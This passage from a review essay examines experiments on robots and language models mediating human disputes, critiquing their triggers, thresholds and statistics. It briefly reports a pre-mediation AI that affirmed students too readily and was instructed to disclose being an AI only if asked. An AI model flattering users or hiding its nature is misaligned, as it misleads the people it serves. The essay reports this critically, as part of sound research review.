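Robotic furniture can intervene even less conspicuously. Weisswange and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadka, Parush and colleagues in which ten couples discussed a real disagreement, some of them on chairs that turned them to face each other. The chairs improved couples' ratings of the conflict's intensity and led to more intimate behaviour. A similar experiment with nine pairs of strangers found no significant effect on how they interacted or felt about each other. Both samples are too small to show that such chairs help couples but not strangers.

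In another experiment in the review, Erel and colleagues had 32 pairs of friends talk about personal problems beside a robotic object. When the object made supportive gestures, the friends' conversations improved on several measures, including how supported people felt, although a third of the participants said the object had no influence on them. *Human-Human-Robot Interaction* likewise reports that a robotic object's responsive gestures improved how two people evaluated each other. People who can't tell that a gesture is affecting them can't easily object to it, so a mediator that relies on such gestures should explain them to both parties beforehand.

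### Counsellors and negotiators that follow a script

Some robots step in without waiting for a conflict. Utami and Bickmore built a couples counsellor using Furhat, a tabletop robot head with a human-like face. According to Weisswange and colleagues, 12 couples took part, and a hidden operator ran a session with a fixed structure. The robot explained exercises, listened attentively and commented on how the couples did. Utami and Bickmore measured mood, closeness, enjoyment, each partner's sense of being understood, and intimate behaviour.

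Utami and Bickmore had no comparison group. If a couple felt closer afterwards, the robot may have helped, but so might the exercises or the time spent paying attention to each other. The couples were also sharing their feelings rather than settling a dispute. A designer can therefore learn from the experiment whether couples will go along with a robot counsellor, but not when the robot should interrupt them.

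*Who is Best at Mediating a Social Conflict?* (Druckman, Adrian and colleagues, 2021) had much better comparisons. In the experiment, 143 pairs of students played out a negotiation over splitting up a company. The mediator was a human, a computer screen or a remote-controlled robot called Telenoid. All three used the same script to diagnose the problem, analyse it and advise the pair on how to resolve it. The researchers compared the pairs' agreements and their ratings of the mediation.

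Because the script was the same, a difference between the groups would come from who or what delivered it. The experiment can help someone choose between a robot and a screen, but it provides no evidence about when either should speak. Druckman and colleagues discuss their findings as responses to novelty, which can encourage creative and divergent thinking. If they are right, the effect of an unfamiliar robot may fade by the third or fourth meeting.

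A robot might also be useful because, as Weisswange and colleagues explain, a human mediator who speaks through it may seem more impartial than one in the room. Druckman and colleagues' design drew on this idea. But a human is still mediating in that case, and an AI mediator would have to earn the same trust by treating both sides fairly.

Giving a mediator a body may affect the conversation more than the outcome. In an experiment by Shamekhi and colleagues, also in the review, 20 pairs made a decision with help from either a loudspeaker or a robot with a face on its screen. Pairs with the robot shared the talking more evenly, but they were no more likely to agree, decided no faster and were no more satisfied with their choice.

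### How the robot speaks

A good intervention can still fail if people dislike how the robot speaks. *The Hidden Influence of Robots* (Semerdzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two ways for a robot to speak. Twenty pairs, nearly all students, spent about 12 minutes brainstorming ways to improve campus life with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They weren't in a dispute, but Pepper could interrupt them unasked, and software chose when.

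Pepper spoke when any one of four things happened:

1. Someone said its name.
2. Someone used a phrase such as "we're stuck".
3. Nobody spoke for seven seconds.
4. The last four turns contained fewer than six meaningful words that hadn't appeared in the eight turns before them.

A small language model then wrote the remark. With ten pairs, Pepper was assertive, speaking fast and telling people what they needed to think about. With the other ten, it was supportive, speaking slowly and praising an idea before adding to it. Both groups had the same triggers, so the thesis compares styles, not timing.

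These triggers would need changing before anyone used them in a clinic. A patient who speaks slowly may need seven seconds to begin an answer, whereas the same silence between two students may well mean that they have run out of ideas. The fourth trigger could also go off when someone repeats an important point because nobody listened the first time.

Semerdzhiev sorted the pairs' remarks into three types: plain disagreement, uncritical agreement, and exploratory talk, in which people give reasons and build on each other's ideas. Pairs with the supportive robot produced significantly more exploratory talk (p = 0.023). The robot's style had no significant effect on the other two types, on how evenly the partners spoke, or on five ratings of how much they felt like a group.

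Only one of the nine comparisons was significant. If style made no difference and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A common correction for nine tests lowers the cut-off to 0.05/9, or about 0.006, and this result's p-value is above that. A warmer voice may well encourage better discussion, but somebody should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the result.

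The interviews raise a more serious concern for a mediator. Participants in both groups reported four changes in their behavior that Semerdzhiev had not intended. They paid attention to Pepper instead of their partner, and they spoke more formally, even to each other. They teamed up to manage the robot, and one pair switched to their native language without discussing it first. They also held back personal matters, and one said, "I don't talk about my emotions to the AI".

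If a patient does the same in front of a mediator, the doctor may never hear what is worrying her. The thesis can't show that Pepper caused this, because Semerdzhiev had no comparison group with a silent robot or no robot, and two students discussing campus food may have little reason to talk about their feelings. The interviewer also asked participants, with their partner in the room, whether the robot had changed how open they felt, which may have prompted some of the answers. An earlier Georgia Tech study that compared a robot with a stuffed toy found no clear loss of openness, but its robot talked much less than Pepper.

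Each style also had a side effect. Some people said the assertive robot narrowed their ideas, while some in the other group began to treat the supportive robot as an expert. The second effect matters more in the workshop sale. If the mediator gently asks the seller whether she has considered her other offer, she may take the question as professional advice to refuse the deal.

Support for one person can also change how the others behave. Semerdzhiev compares his results with an experiment by Sebo and colleagues (2020), in which a robot encouraged team members with remarks such as "good idea". Outsiders contributed more after the robot encouraged them, but the established members gave each other less support. A mediator that keeps encouraging the patient might similarly make her son feel that he no longer needs to encourage her himself.

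*New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* (Dolan, 2025) reports another experiment on style. A robot's feedback during a joint task changed how close two people felt to each other, and the effect depended on the robot's appearance and how it communicated. A designer therefore can't assume a remark that works from one robot will work from another.

Neither style made the partners speak more evenly. Semerdzhiev thinks this is because they were already fairly equal, so the robot had nothing to correct. The patient and her son are not equal, so an experiment by Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024), which Semerdzhiev summarises, is more relevant to them. The robot in that experiment adjusted its nonverbal signals to the group's hierarchy. Dominant speakers talked less, and their satisfaction did not fall significantly.

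### Which experiments varied the timing

None of the six main experiments changed only the moment at which the robot stepped in.

| Experiment | What set the robot off | Who chose the moment | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a team | An attack by a confederate | Hidden operator | The kind of attack, and whether the robot responded |
| Children's disputes | The start of a dispute over a toy | Hidden operator | Whether the robot responded |
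| Kip1 | Loud or continuous talk | Software | Whether the robot reacted or only breathed |
| Couples counsellor | The plan of the session | Hidden operator, following the plan | No comparison group |
| Company negotiation | The script | The script | Robot, human or screen |
| Campus brainstorming | A name, a phrase, silence or repetition | Software | Assertive or supportive speech |

The first two experiments are the most useful for deciding *whether* to intervene, because each compared a response with silence during the same kind of event. Jung and colleagues also varied the event and reported greater awareness of conflict after personal attacks, so the event that triggers a robot's response can matter as well as what the robot says. Neither experiment compared an immediate response with one that came a minute later, or with one given only after a second offence.

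The Kip1 study comes closer to testing timing, since one robot moved in response to the conversation and the other didn't. But the reacting robot also made larger and more varied movements, and people may have looked at it for that reason alone. To separate the effects of timing and movement, researchers could record when Kip1 shivered during one couple's argument and have it shiver at the same times during another's. If both couples responded alike, good timing would matter less than the movement itself.

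The experiments also don't measure the harm of a false alarm, which a designer needs to know to set an intervention threshold. Horvitz's formula uses both this harm, C, and the benefit of a correct intervention, B. Comparing a robot that responds to real disputes with one that ignores them gives some idea of B. To measure C, researchers would have to make the robot step in when nothing was wrong, for instance by having it object to an insult that nobody made. The woman who stopped talking when Kip1 leaned towards her shows that such harm exists, but one anecdote isn't enough to estimate its size.

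### Hidden operators and staged conflicts

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls the robot. In Weisswange and colleagues' review, 20 of 49 laboratory experiments used this method, as did 3 of 10 studies in more realistic settings. The method lets researchers find out whether an intervention is worth automating before they spend years building a detector.

But an operator is probably a much better detector than current software. Suppose children settle 40% of their disputes constructively by themselves and 60% when a robot flags the dispute. An operator who catches every dispute raises the overall figure to 60%. Software that catches only 40% of them raises it to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%, or 48%, so most of the benefit disappears even before anyone counts false alarms. (These figures are invented, but a recall of 40% is slightly better than Georgia Tech's detector achieved.)

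An operator may also wait for a pause or notice that a child is about to give the toy back. Unless the researchers write down these judgments, a programmer can't turn them into a rule. Software controlled both Kip1 and Pepper, so their mistakes are more informative for someone building a real mediator.

Staging a conflict has a similar advantage and drawback. When a confederate delivers an insult, the researchers know exactly when it happened and can give every team nearly the same one. They can then judge the robot's response without arguing over whether there was anything to respond to. But the confederate has no continuing relationship with the victim and won't resent being corrected, so these experiments have no equivalent of interpreters' fear that a doctor might retaliate against a patient.

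The couples in the Kip1 study had real relationships and disagreements, and the children were fighting over real toys. Such cases are less common in the field than they should be. Weisswange and colleagues found that researchers often design a robot for people who know each other and then test it on strangers, usually students. Of the 68 designs tested on participants, a fifth used conditions that didn't match the original idea, and another 17% matched it only in part. The mismatch matters because a student can refuse a robot's suggestion without much consequence, while a patient may worry about annoying the clinic that provided the robot. In an earlier paper, *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (2023), Weisswange, Javed and colleagues observe that the design often depends on which robots and laboratory set-ups are available.

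### Short sessions and small groups

The brainstorming lasted about 12 minutes, the couples' arguments 15 and the children's play 50. None of these sessions was long enough to show what happens once people get used to the robot. In the Delft study, participants with more experience of conversational AI felt a stronger sense of belonging to their group, whichever style Pepper used. Semerdzhiev suggests that newcomers gave more of their attention to the robot and less to their partner. If so, the robot may distract people less with practice.

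The benefits may also shrink with repetition. The man who called Kip1 stupid looked at it the first time it shivered and ignored it after that. If an intervention does less good each time, B falls during the conversation and the threshold should rise, so the mediator would need stronger evidence to respond to an insult late in a meeting than to the first one. But parties who have learned that a mediator's warnings are usually right might take them more seriously, which would raise B and lower the threshold. Only repeated sessions with the same people could settle this, and Weisswange and colleagues report that researchers tested most designs in just one experiment.

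Small samples make it hard to interpret results that aren't significant. With 15 couples in each group, as in the Kip1 study, a difference must be slightly larger than one standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten pairs in each group, as at Delft, the difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect, so both experiments could easily have missed harms that a clinic would care about.

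The small studies in this field are hard to combine because researchers rarely measure the same thing. Weisswange and colleagues counted 39 established questionnaires and coding schemes, only four of which appear in more than one paper. Nearly a fifth of the designs tested on people had no comparison group. The rest used varying baselines, such as a screen or a motionless robot, and only a few studies compared mediation with no mediation.

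## Experiments with language models as mediators

Disputes held by text chat are easier to stage than sessions with a robot, so researchers can run more of them and leave some unmediated for comparison. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), an early test of language models, used 50 invented disputes instead of live ones. Each was four messages long, about things like noisy dogs and undelivered orders. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a human each chose one to three kinds of intervention from a Canadian government list of 13, and both then wrote a message based on the human's choice. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the model's choice at least as good as the human's in 62% of the disputes, and its message at least as good in 84%.

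The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes, the human's in 19 and neither in 9. The humans were co-authors of the paper with no training in mediation. The mediator always spoke after the fourth message, so the test did not cover when to speak. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, includes the decision about when to speak and has a real person in the dispute.

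### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of role-played disputes between people from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue over the refund (full, partial or none), whether each will withdraw their review, and who should apologise.

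Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most. The more of those points the final deal delivered, the larger the seller's bonus, up to $3. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away, and walking away meant no bonus.

An AI mediator attended 55 of the disputes, and a novice human mediator, recruited from the same website as the sellers, attended another 50. The remaining 59 had no mediator. A mediator could add a message each time the buyer or seller spoke.

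### How the AI decided when to speak

The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which listed five reasons to intervene:

1. The conversation becomes heated, with personal attacks or hostile language.
2. The parties reach a deadlock.
3. They seem to misunderstand each other.
4. One of them makes demands that the other can't possibly meet.
5. One of them asks the mediator to step in.

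The instructions added that a mediator need not speak every turn and should consider how recently it last did.

After each message from a party, the AI mediator used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to rate the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger, slower GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. Using GPT-5 only for these messages kept the chat moving.

Hale and Gratch chose 7 as the intervention threshold after trying several cutoffs on recorded KODIS disputes and finding that 7 produced more interventions in the disputes that ended in impasse. They didn't base it on the harm of a false alarm or a missed case, and a rating of 8 doesn't mean that an intervention has an 80% chance of being warranted.

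An earlier paper from the same group, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, shows that such ratings are related to how disputes end. Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,782 KODIS disputes one exchange at a time. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled, and were higher when the parties reported more frustration. But these averages cover whole disputes, including the final exchanges, when failure was already obvious, so they don't show how early the model could detect that a dispute was failing.

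Impasse is also an imperfect sign that an intervention was warranted, because mediation can't resolve some disputes and could have improved the terms of some that settled without it. The cutoff may not transfer well between models, since GPT-5 mini's ratings on the ten-point scale may differ from GPT-4's. Hale and Gratch used the same cutoff in every AI-mediated dispute, so their results can't show whether a cutoff of 5 or 9 would have worked better.

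### Impasses, emotion and joint gains

| Mediator | Disputes | Interventions per dispute | Ended in impasse | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 7.1 | 47.3% | 38% |
| None | 59 | – | 54.2% | – |
| Novice human | 50 | 6.2 | 58.0% | 7% |

Chance could easily produce differences in impasse rates this large (p = .53). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from 25 percentage points fewer impasses with the AI mediator than with no mediator to 11 points more. If the true difference is the 7 points seen here, an experiment would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

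The clearest result is that the share of negative emotion in sellers' messages fell significantly, from 0.24 just before the AI mediator intervened to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with human mediators. To measure this share, Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 divide a total of 1 among six emotions and "neutral" for each message, following a method from *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), and then added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness.

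Angry people often calm down by themselves, so the drop in negative emotion alone wouldn't show that the AI helped. Hale and Gratch therefore had GPT-5 mini read the unmediated disputes and mark every point where it would have triggered a message. They found no significant fall in negative emotion between the seller's messages before and after each mark. This baseline is the best part of the design because it compares intervening with staying silent at similar moments, which most of the robot experiments didn't do.

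The moments in the mediated and unmediated runs aren't perfectly matched, because a live mediator has already changed the conversation by its third message. In an unmediated run, the model hasn't intervened earlier, so a recent intervention can't be its reason for holding back.

The emotion scores are a bigger weakness. Hale and Gratch asked people to rate 50 of the sellers' messages and compared their ratings with GPT-4.1's. The correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear, so the fear scores were almost unrelated to the fear people saw. Yet when Hale and Gratch analysed the three emotions separately, fear showed as strong an effect as anger (p = .07 for each).

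The scores also measure how messages are worded rather than how people feel. If the mediator asks whether a partial refund would be acceptable, the seller will probably reply about refunds, and that reply may read as calmer than the last one even if the seller is just as angry.

The other main result concerns joint gains, meaning deals that leave the two sides better off in total because each gives way on what matters less to them. Hale and Gratch measure the scope for such deals, called integrative potential, by comparing the two lists of points:

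integrative potential = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

Here **b** is the buyer's list and **s** is the seller's. The potential is 0 if both divide their points in the same way and approaches 1 if they care about entirely different things. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 16 on getting the seller's review withdrawn, 14 on keeping its own review and 13 on an apology. Suppose a seller puts 70 points on getting rid of the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues. The potential is then about 0.6. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer withdraws the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 70, compared with 14 and 10 if there is no refund and the review stays up. If the seller instead had the average preferences in the experiment, and so cared most about refusing the refund, the potential would be only about 0.08 and the two would have much less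 to trade.

As the potential rose, joint points rose more steeply with the AI mediator than with the human ones, but the difference in slope narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it can show at most that the AI did better than novices, not that it did better than having no mediator. Impasses counted as zero points, so a mediator could also raise the average by producing more deals without producing better ones. The title's claim that AI mediators "create value" is therefore stronger than the evidence.

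The AI tended to suggest trade-offs, which may plausibly explain any extra gains. In one message, it offered the parties a choice of two complete packages, while a typical message from a human mediator was that both sides would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch leave it to future studies to test whether the AI's suggestions caused the gains.

### The buyer was also an AI

In KODIS, impasses tend to happen when a seller answers an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers never get angry. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer so that more of their disputes would need a mediator. This seems to have worked, because 54% of the unmediated disputes ended in impasse, compared with about 18% of the disputes between two people in KODIS. Sellers settled less often even though they had more reason to settle, since this experiment paid them nothing if they failed to agree, while KODIS paid people $0.70.

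A different model in the buyer's role might have changed the results a lot. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four models each play out the jersey dispute against a copy of itself. All four expressed more anger than human disputants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53% of disputes.

Giving the models human personalities didn't make them reliable substitutes for people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, found that more agreeable models got worse deals, whereas personality didn't significantly predict how well people did. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated customers are too polite in after-sales disputes, so researchers can't correct for an AI buyer's behavior by assuming that it is always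 angrier than a person.

The AI buyer also affects the joint gains, because both sides must accept a trade. GPT-4o may be unusually likely to accept a neatly structured proposal from another OpenAI model, while a person who feels cheated over a present for a sick child might reject it.

*SpeakSoftly* (2026) shows that experiments with two human parties are feasible. Couples argued by text about conflicts from their own lives, with AI suggestions beside the chat, first under controlled conditions and then during four weeks of voluntary use. They could withhold any conversation they thought too private from the study, so its data may miss the most sensitive arguments.

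### What the mediators knew, and how they were paid

Both the human and the AI mediators could see how each side had divided its points. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes one of a mediator's hardest tasks, finding out what each side cares about most. The second buyer of the workshop won't hand over a list showing that he cares more about the completion date than the price. If he tells the mediator this in confidence, the mediator could reveal it by proposing a higher price for an earlier date.

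People's priorities also change as they argue. When sellers stated their preferences again after the dispute, these correlated only moderately (0.58) with their original rankings. A deal that scores well on the original rankings may not be the one a seller wants by the end.

The human mediators were a weak comparison. They had no professional training, and their group had the highest impasse rate, so they may have been no better than no mediator. They also earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the parties agreed, a kind of fee that the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* advise against. A professional might have spoken less often or met each side alone. Hale and Gratch say that high-stakes use would require a comparison with trained mediators.

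### Who decides when the AI keeps proposing terms?

The AI mediator was supposed to let the parties resolve the dispute by themselves if possible, and it intervened an average of seven times per dispute. It couldn't force anyone to agree, and 26 of its 55 disputes ended with someone walking away. In that sense the parties kept their self-determination, which Hale and Gratch say an AI mediator must not infringe. They also observe that its tendency to suggest solutions resembles evaluative mediation.

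Bush and Folger would probably object that a mediator who keeps drafting packages takes the dispute out of the parties' hands. The untrained evaluators in Tan and colleagues' study shared some of this concern. They gave lower ratings to messages written by humans that proposed very specific solutions or assigned blame, because they thought a mediator shouldn't do either. In the later experiment, the AI made the specific proposals.

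A choice between package A and package B leaves out the option of walking away. That did no financial harm here, because impasse paid nothing and any deal paid at least as much. But with those payoffs, no seller could fall into the agreement trap, so the experiment couldn't detect a mediator that leads people into it. Leaving out the option of walking away could cost the workshop seller $5,000 if the mediator offered her two ways to complete the $95,000 sale and never mentioned the other buyer.

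The original KODIS payments would allow a better test. They guaranteed each party $0.70 of a possible $3 bonus if the two reached no deal, so a deal worth less than about 23 of a party's 100 points left that party worse off than no deal. Researchers could repeat the experiment with those payments and count how many such deals each mediator produced. They could also have the mediator ask whether both parties want a proposal before making one, which might keep most of the gains and leave more of the decision to the parties.

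### Observers and novices

The group tested whether outsiders approved of an AI mediator's decisions before putting it into live disputes. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported a first version of this work in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, and the 2026 paper gives the details. Novices read recorded disputes message by message and stepped in where they saw fit. Another 106 people then each compared a novice's intervention with GPT-4's in the same dispute, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's intervention by 71 to 35 and rated its timing higher, at 7.7 out of 10 against 7.0 for the novices'.

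The comparison used only 20 disputes, and both the model and the novice had chosen to intervene in all of them. No observer judged a decision to stay silent, so the two-to-one preference does not measure how often either one intervenes when no help is needed. The observers also did not see how the parties would have replied.

For the second study in the 2026 paper, the researchers recruited 98 groups of three people, each with a buyer, a seller and a novice mediator. Parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator did not, but the difference was not significant. The mediators nevertheless rated their own work more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

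The researchers then asked GPT-4o where it would have intervened in each dispute and measured how closely the novice had matched it. They kept a running total of each mediator's interventions and added up the differences between the totals after every message. Suppose a novice intervenes once, after message 3, and the model would have intervened once, after message 5. The totals differ by one after messages 3 and 4, so the distance is 2. If the model would never have intervened in a 12-message dispute, the totals differ by one after each of messages 3 through 12, so the distance is 10.

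Novices who acted more like the model got better results. Parties felt better about the outcome, the process and each other, and the impasse rate was 11% in the half of disputes with the closest match and 29% in the other half. (When the researchers used the full range of distances instead of two halves, the link with impasse was weaker, at p = .08.)

This doesn't show that copying the model would make someone a better mediator. In a friendly dispute, the novice and the model may both stay silent throughout. That counts as a perfect match, but the parties would have settled anyway. The measure also doesn't adjust for length, so a single disagreement between the novice and the model produces a larger distance in a longer dispute. If hard disputes run longer, they will look like cases where the novice departed from the model.

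A second measure avoids some of these problems by checking whether the novice and the model intervened for the same kind of reason and excluding disputes where the novice never spoke. A closer match was again associated with significantly fewer impasses (p = .013). This correlation is better evidence that the model identifies what a dispute needs, but it doesn't establish causation.

### Talking to each side before or after the negotiation

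An AI can also help without interrupting, by talking to each party privately beforehand. Mediators call this pre-mediation and often skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive talks before the first session in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

Bergen and Kraus built a pre-mediation system from several copies of GPT-4o. One talks to the party, another estimates what the party wants, a third checks each message before it goes out, and the last writes a report for a human mediator. In their first study, 38 students spent eight to ten minutes preparing for a quarrel with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose significantly in both groups, by about two-thirds of a point on a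 five-point scale. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

But the AI agreed with the students too readily. It affirmed what they said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important. A party who becomes more attached to every demand may be harder to reach a deal with.

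For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. They also made the checking stricter, so it rejected 22.2% of draft messages instead of 2.6%. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their gain in trust was no longer significant. With so few students, this could be chance, or people may trust a mediator more when it agrees with them.

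Neither study included the negotiation, so nobody knows whether the preparation led to better agreements. The AI's instructions also go against the Virginia guide's advice on disclosure, because they tell it to introduce itself as a mediator and to admit that it is an AI only if asked.

Pre-mediation would suit the clinic well. Before the appointment, the AI could ask the patient whether she wants her son to answer for her, and on which subjects. Her answers would give the AI instructions to follow and a sample of how slowly she normally speaks, and both should reduce false alarms. Someone would have to make sure she answered the questions herself.

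An AI can also wait until the parties have made a deal and then try to improve it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides in confidence and drafted a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Unlike Hale and Gratch's mediator, GPT-4.1 started with no list of either side's priorities and relied on what people chose to tell it. Once the price is fixed, a buyer has less reason to hide an urgent deadline, because the seller can no longer use it to charge more.

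Both sides accepted the new version in 65 of 75 pairs. People in the group with the AI rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in a group that kept its original deals. The second group had no interview, so part of the difference may come from the extra attention the first group received. The revised agreements mostly added practical terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer, and left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs.

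Each party's veto protects both of them from a worse deal, but it would come too late for the workshop seller, because her $95,000 agreement would already be binding and the buyer would have no reason to accept a higher price. Deciding on the lowest price she would take, in a private talk that morning, could help her more. If she forgot that price by the end of a long afternoon, someone would still have to remind her before she signed.

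## Tests on simulated disputes

The basketball jersey experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* needed more than 200 people to test one dispute and one cutoff. When language models play the parties as well as the mediator, researchers can run thousands of disputes without recruiting anyone or exposing a private quarrel, and a bad mediator harms nobody. They can repeat a dispute without the mediator, which doesn't work with people because they remember the first attempt. They can also change just one feature of a dispute, such as how easily the parties get angry. But the results describe how models respond to a mediator, and people may respond differently.

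### ProMediate's easy and hard disputes

*ProMediate*, which appeared in October 2025, uses six negotiations that Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation supplies for training students. In one, a health plan and a drug company discuss the price of a new antidepressant. Each case has three to six parties, all played by Claude Sonnet 4. Before each turn, the mediator decides whether to speak. If it does, no party speaks that turn. Otherwise, the party with the strongest motivation to talk goes next.

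The test compares two mediators that both decide when to speak before working out what to say. The generic mediator has a short list of reasons to speak, such as a stalled conversation. The "socially intelligent" mediator looks for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication. It speaks if its motivation to step in, rated from 1 to 5, is high enough. Its instructions suggest speaking every five to seven turns, but in practice it was more active than the generic mediator.

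The parties compete in hard disputes and have no set style in medium ones. In one kind of easy dispute they accommodate each other, and in the other they avoid contentious topics. After each turn, GPT-4.1 scores how far the parties agree. The table shows the rise in the average score, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten.

| Parties' style | Difficulty | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
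|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | Easy | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | Easy | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| None set | Medium | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | Hard | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

*ProMediate* concludes that an active mediator is most useful in hard disputes, but adds little in easy ones and can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. However, the two kinds of easy dispute gave opposite results. The social mediator added 3.9 points with accommodating parties, about as much as in hard disputes. With avoiding parties, it did 4.2 points worse than no mediator. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations drawn from only six cases, so differences this large could be partly due to chance.

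The mediator's instructions may explain the poor result with avoiding parties. These parties settle the easier topics first and put off the rest, but the mediator has to remind people of any topic they haven't discussed. The mediator may simply have made them talk about the things they disagreed on, in which case a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the negotiation was worse.

A similar problem affects *ProMediate*'s attempt to measure the quality of interventions. GPT-4.1 rated how well each message dealt with the problem at hand, but the ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with later changes in agreement. The paper suggests this is because competing parties reject even good suggestions, and because a skilled mediator sometimes lowers agreement for a while by bringing a hidden disagreement into the open. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 is a poor judge of mediation.

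Responding faster didn't guarantee a larger rise in agreement either. In a comparison of three models on one case, Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest after agreement fell, and agreement rose by 4.7 points over the conversation, compared with 9.3 points for o4-mini, the slowest.

### How SoCRATES builds its disputes

*SoCRATES* (June 2026) replaces the classroom cases with 40 scenarios taken from real conflicts. An OpenAI research agent searches the web for well-documented disputes in eight areas, from sales and healthcare to international relations. GPT-5.4 then rewrites each one as a fictional dispute between two parties, with up to four topics, each with a fixed set of options. For example, the planned closure of a New York hospital became an argument between a hospital network and its regulator over what replaces the emergency department, who pays neighbouring hospitals to expand, what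 happens to the staff, and whether the network apologises.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays both parties. Each party has a private goal, a fallback if the talks fail, and 100 points divided among the topics to show what matters most to it. They take turns in a fixed order until they agree, one walks away, or they reach 100 turns. The researchers ran every candidate scenario three times without a mediator and kept only those that ended in impasse every time.

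Each of the 40 scenarios then appears in 15 conditions. One is the original, and the other 14 each change one thing:

- **Style:** the parties compete, avoid or accommodate (3 conditions).
- **Number of parties:** a third party joins (1).
- **History:** the background is five times as long (1).
- **Emotion:** both parties are calm, both are reactive, or there is one of each (3).
- **Culture:** the parties have American, Chinese or Korean profiles, in six pairings (6).

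That makes 600 runs for each mediator. The researchers tested eight models as mediators, for a total of 4,800 runs, and compared each run with an unmediated one.

These mediators have to infer the parties' priorities from the conversation, whereas those in the jersey dispute could see them. The mediator's instructions favour silence if the conversation is flowing well, the parties are having a personal exchange, or the mediator is unsure. They favour speaking if the talks have stalled or drifted, tension is rising, the mediator can clear up confusion, or someone has asked it a question.

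### Three scores, with small numbers

All three of the test's scores depend on the consensus score, *S*, which measures agreement. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the finished conversation once for each topic and finds the turns that discuss it or change someone's position. It rates agreement from 1 to 5 at each of those turns, and the rating stays the same until the topic comes up again. *S* is the average across topics, rescaled from 0 to 1.

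The researchers compared this method's scores with those of two expert raters on 1,844 short exchanges and found a correlation of 0.82. *ProMediate*'s method, which scores every topic at every turn, reached 0.37. The experts were graduate students, not professional negotiators, but a researcher trained in negotiation supervised them and they agreed closely with each other. They rated how far the parties agreed, not whether the mediator should have spoken, so the correlation is good evidence for *S* but doesn't validate the score for timing.

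That score, intervention timeliness, starts from a drop, meaning a fall in *S* of at least 0.1 from one turn to the next. The delay is the number of turns before the mediator next speaks:

timeliness = 100 × (1 − delay / 10)

Suppose *S* falls from 0.50 to 0.35 at turn 20. A mediator that responds at once scores 100, one that waits until turn 23 scores 100 × (1 − 3/10) = 70, and one that says nothing for ten turns scores 0. The final score is the average across all the drops in a conversation.

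Intervention effectiveness compares *S* just before a message with *S* five turns after it, as a share of the agreement still missing:

effectiveness = 100 × (*S* after − *S* before) / (1 − *S* before)

If *S* rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the message scores 100 × 0.15/0.60 = 25. If it falls to 0.34, the message scores −10.

Consensus gain applies the same idea to the end of the conversation, using the unmediated run as the baseline:

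consensus gain = 100 × (*S* mediated − *S* unmediated) / (1 − *S* unmediated)

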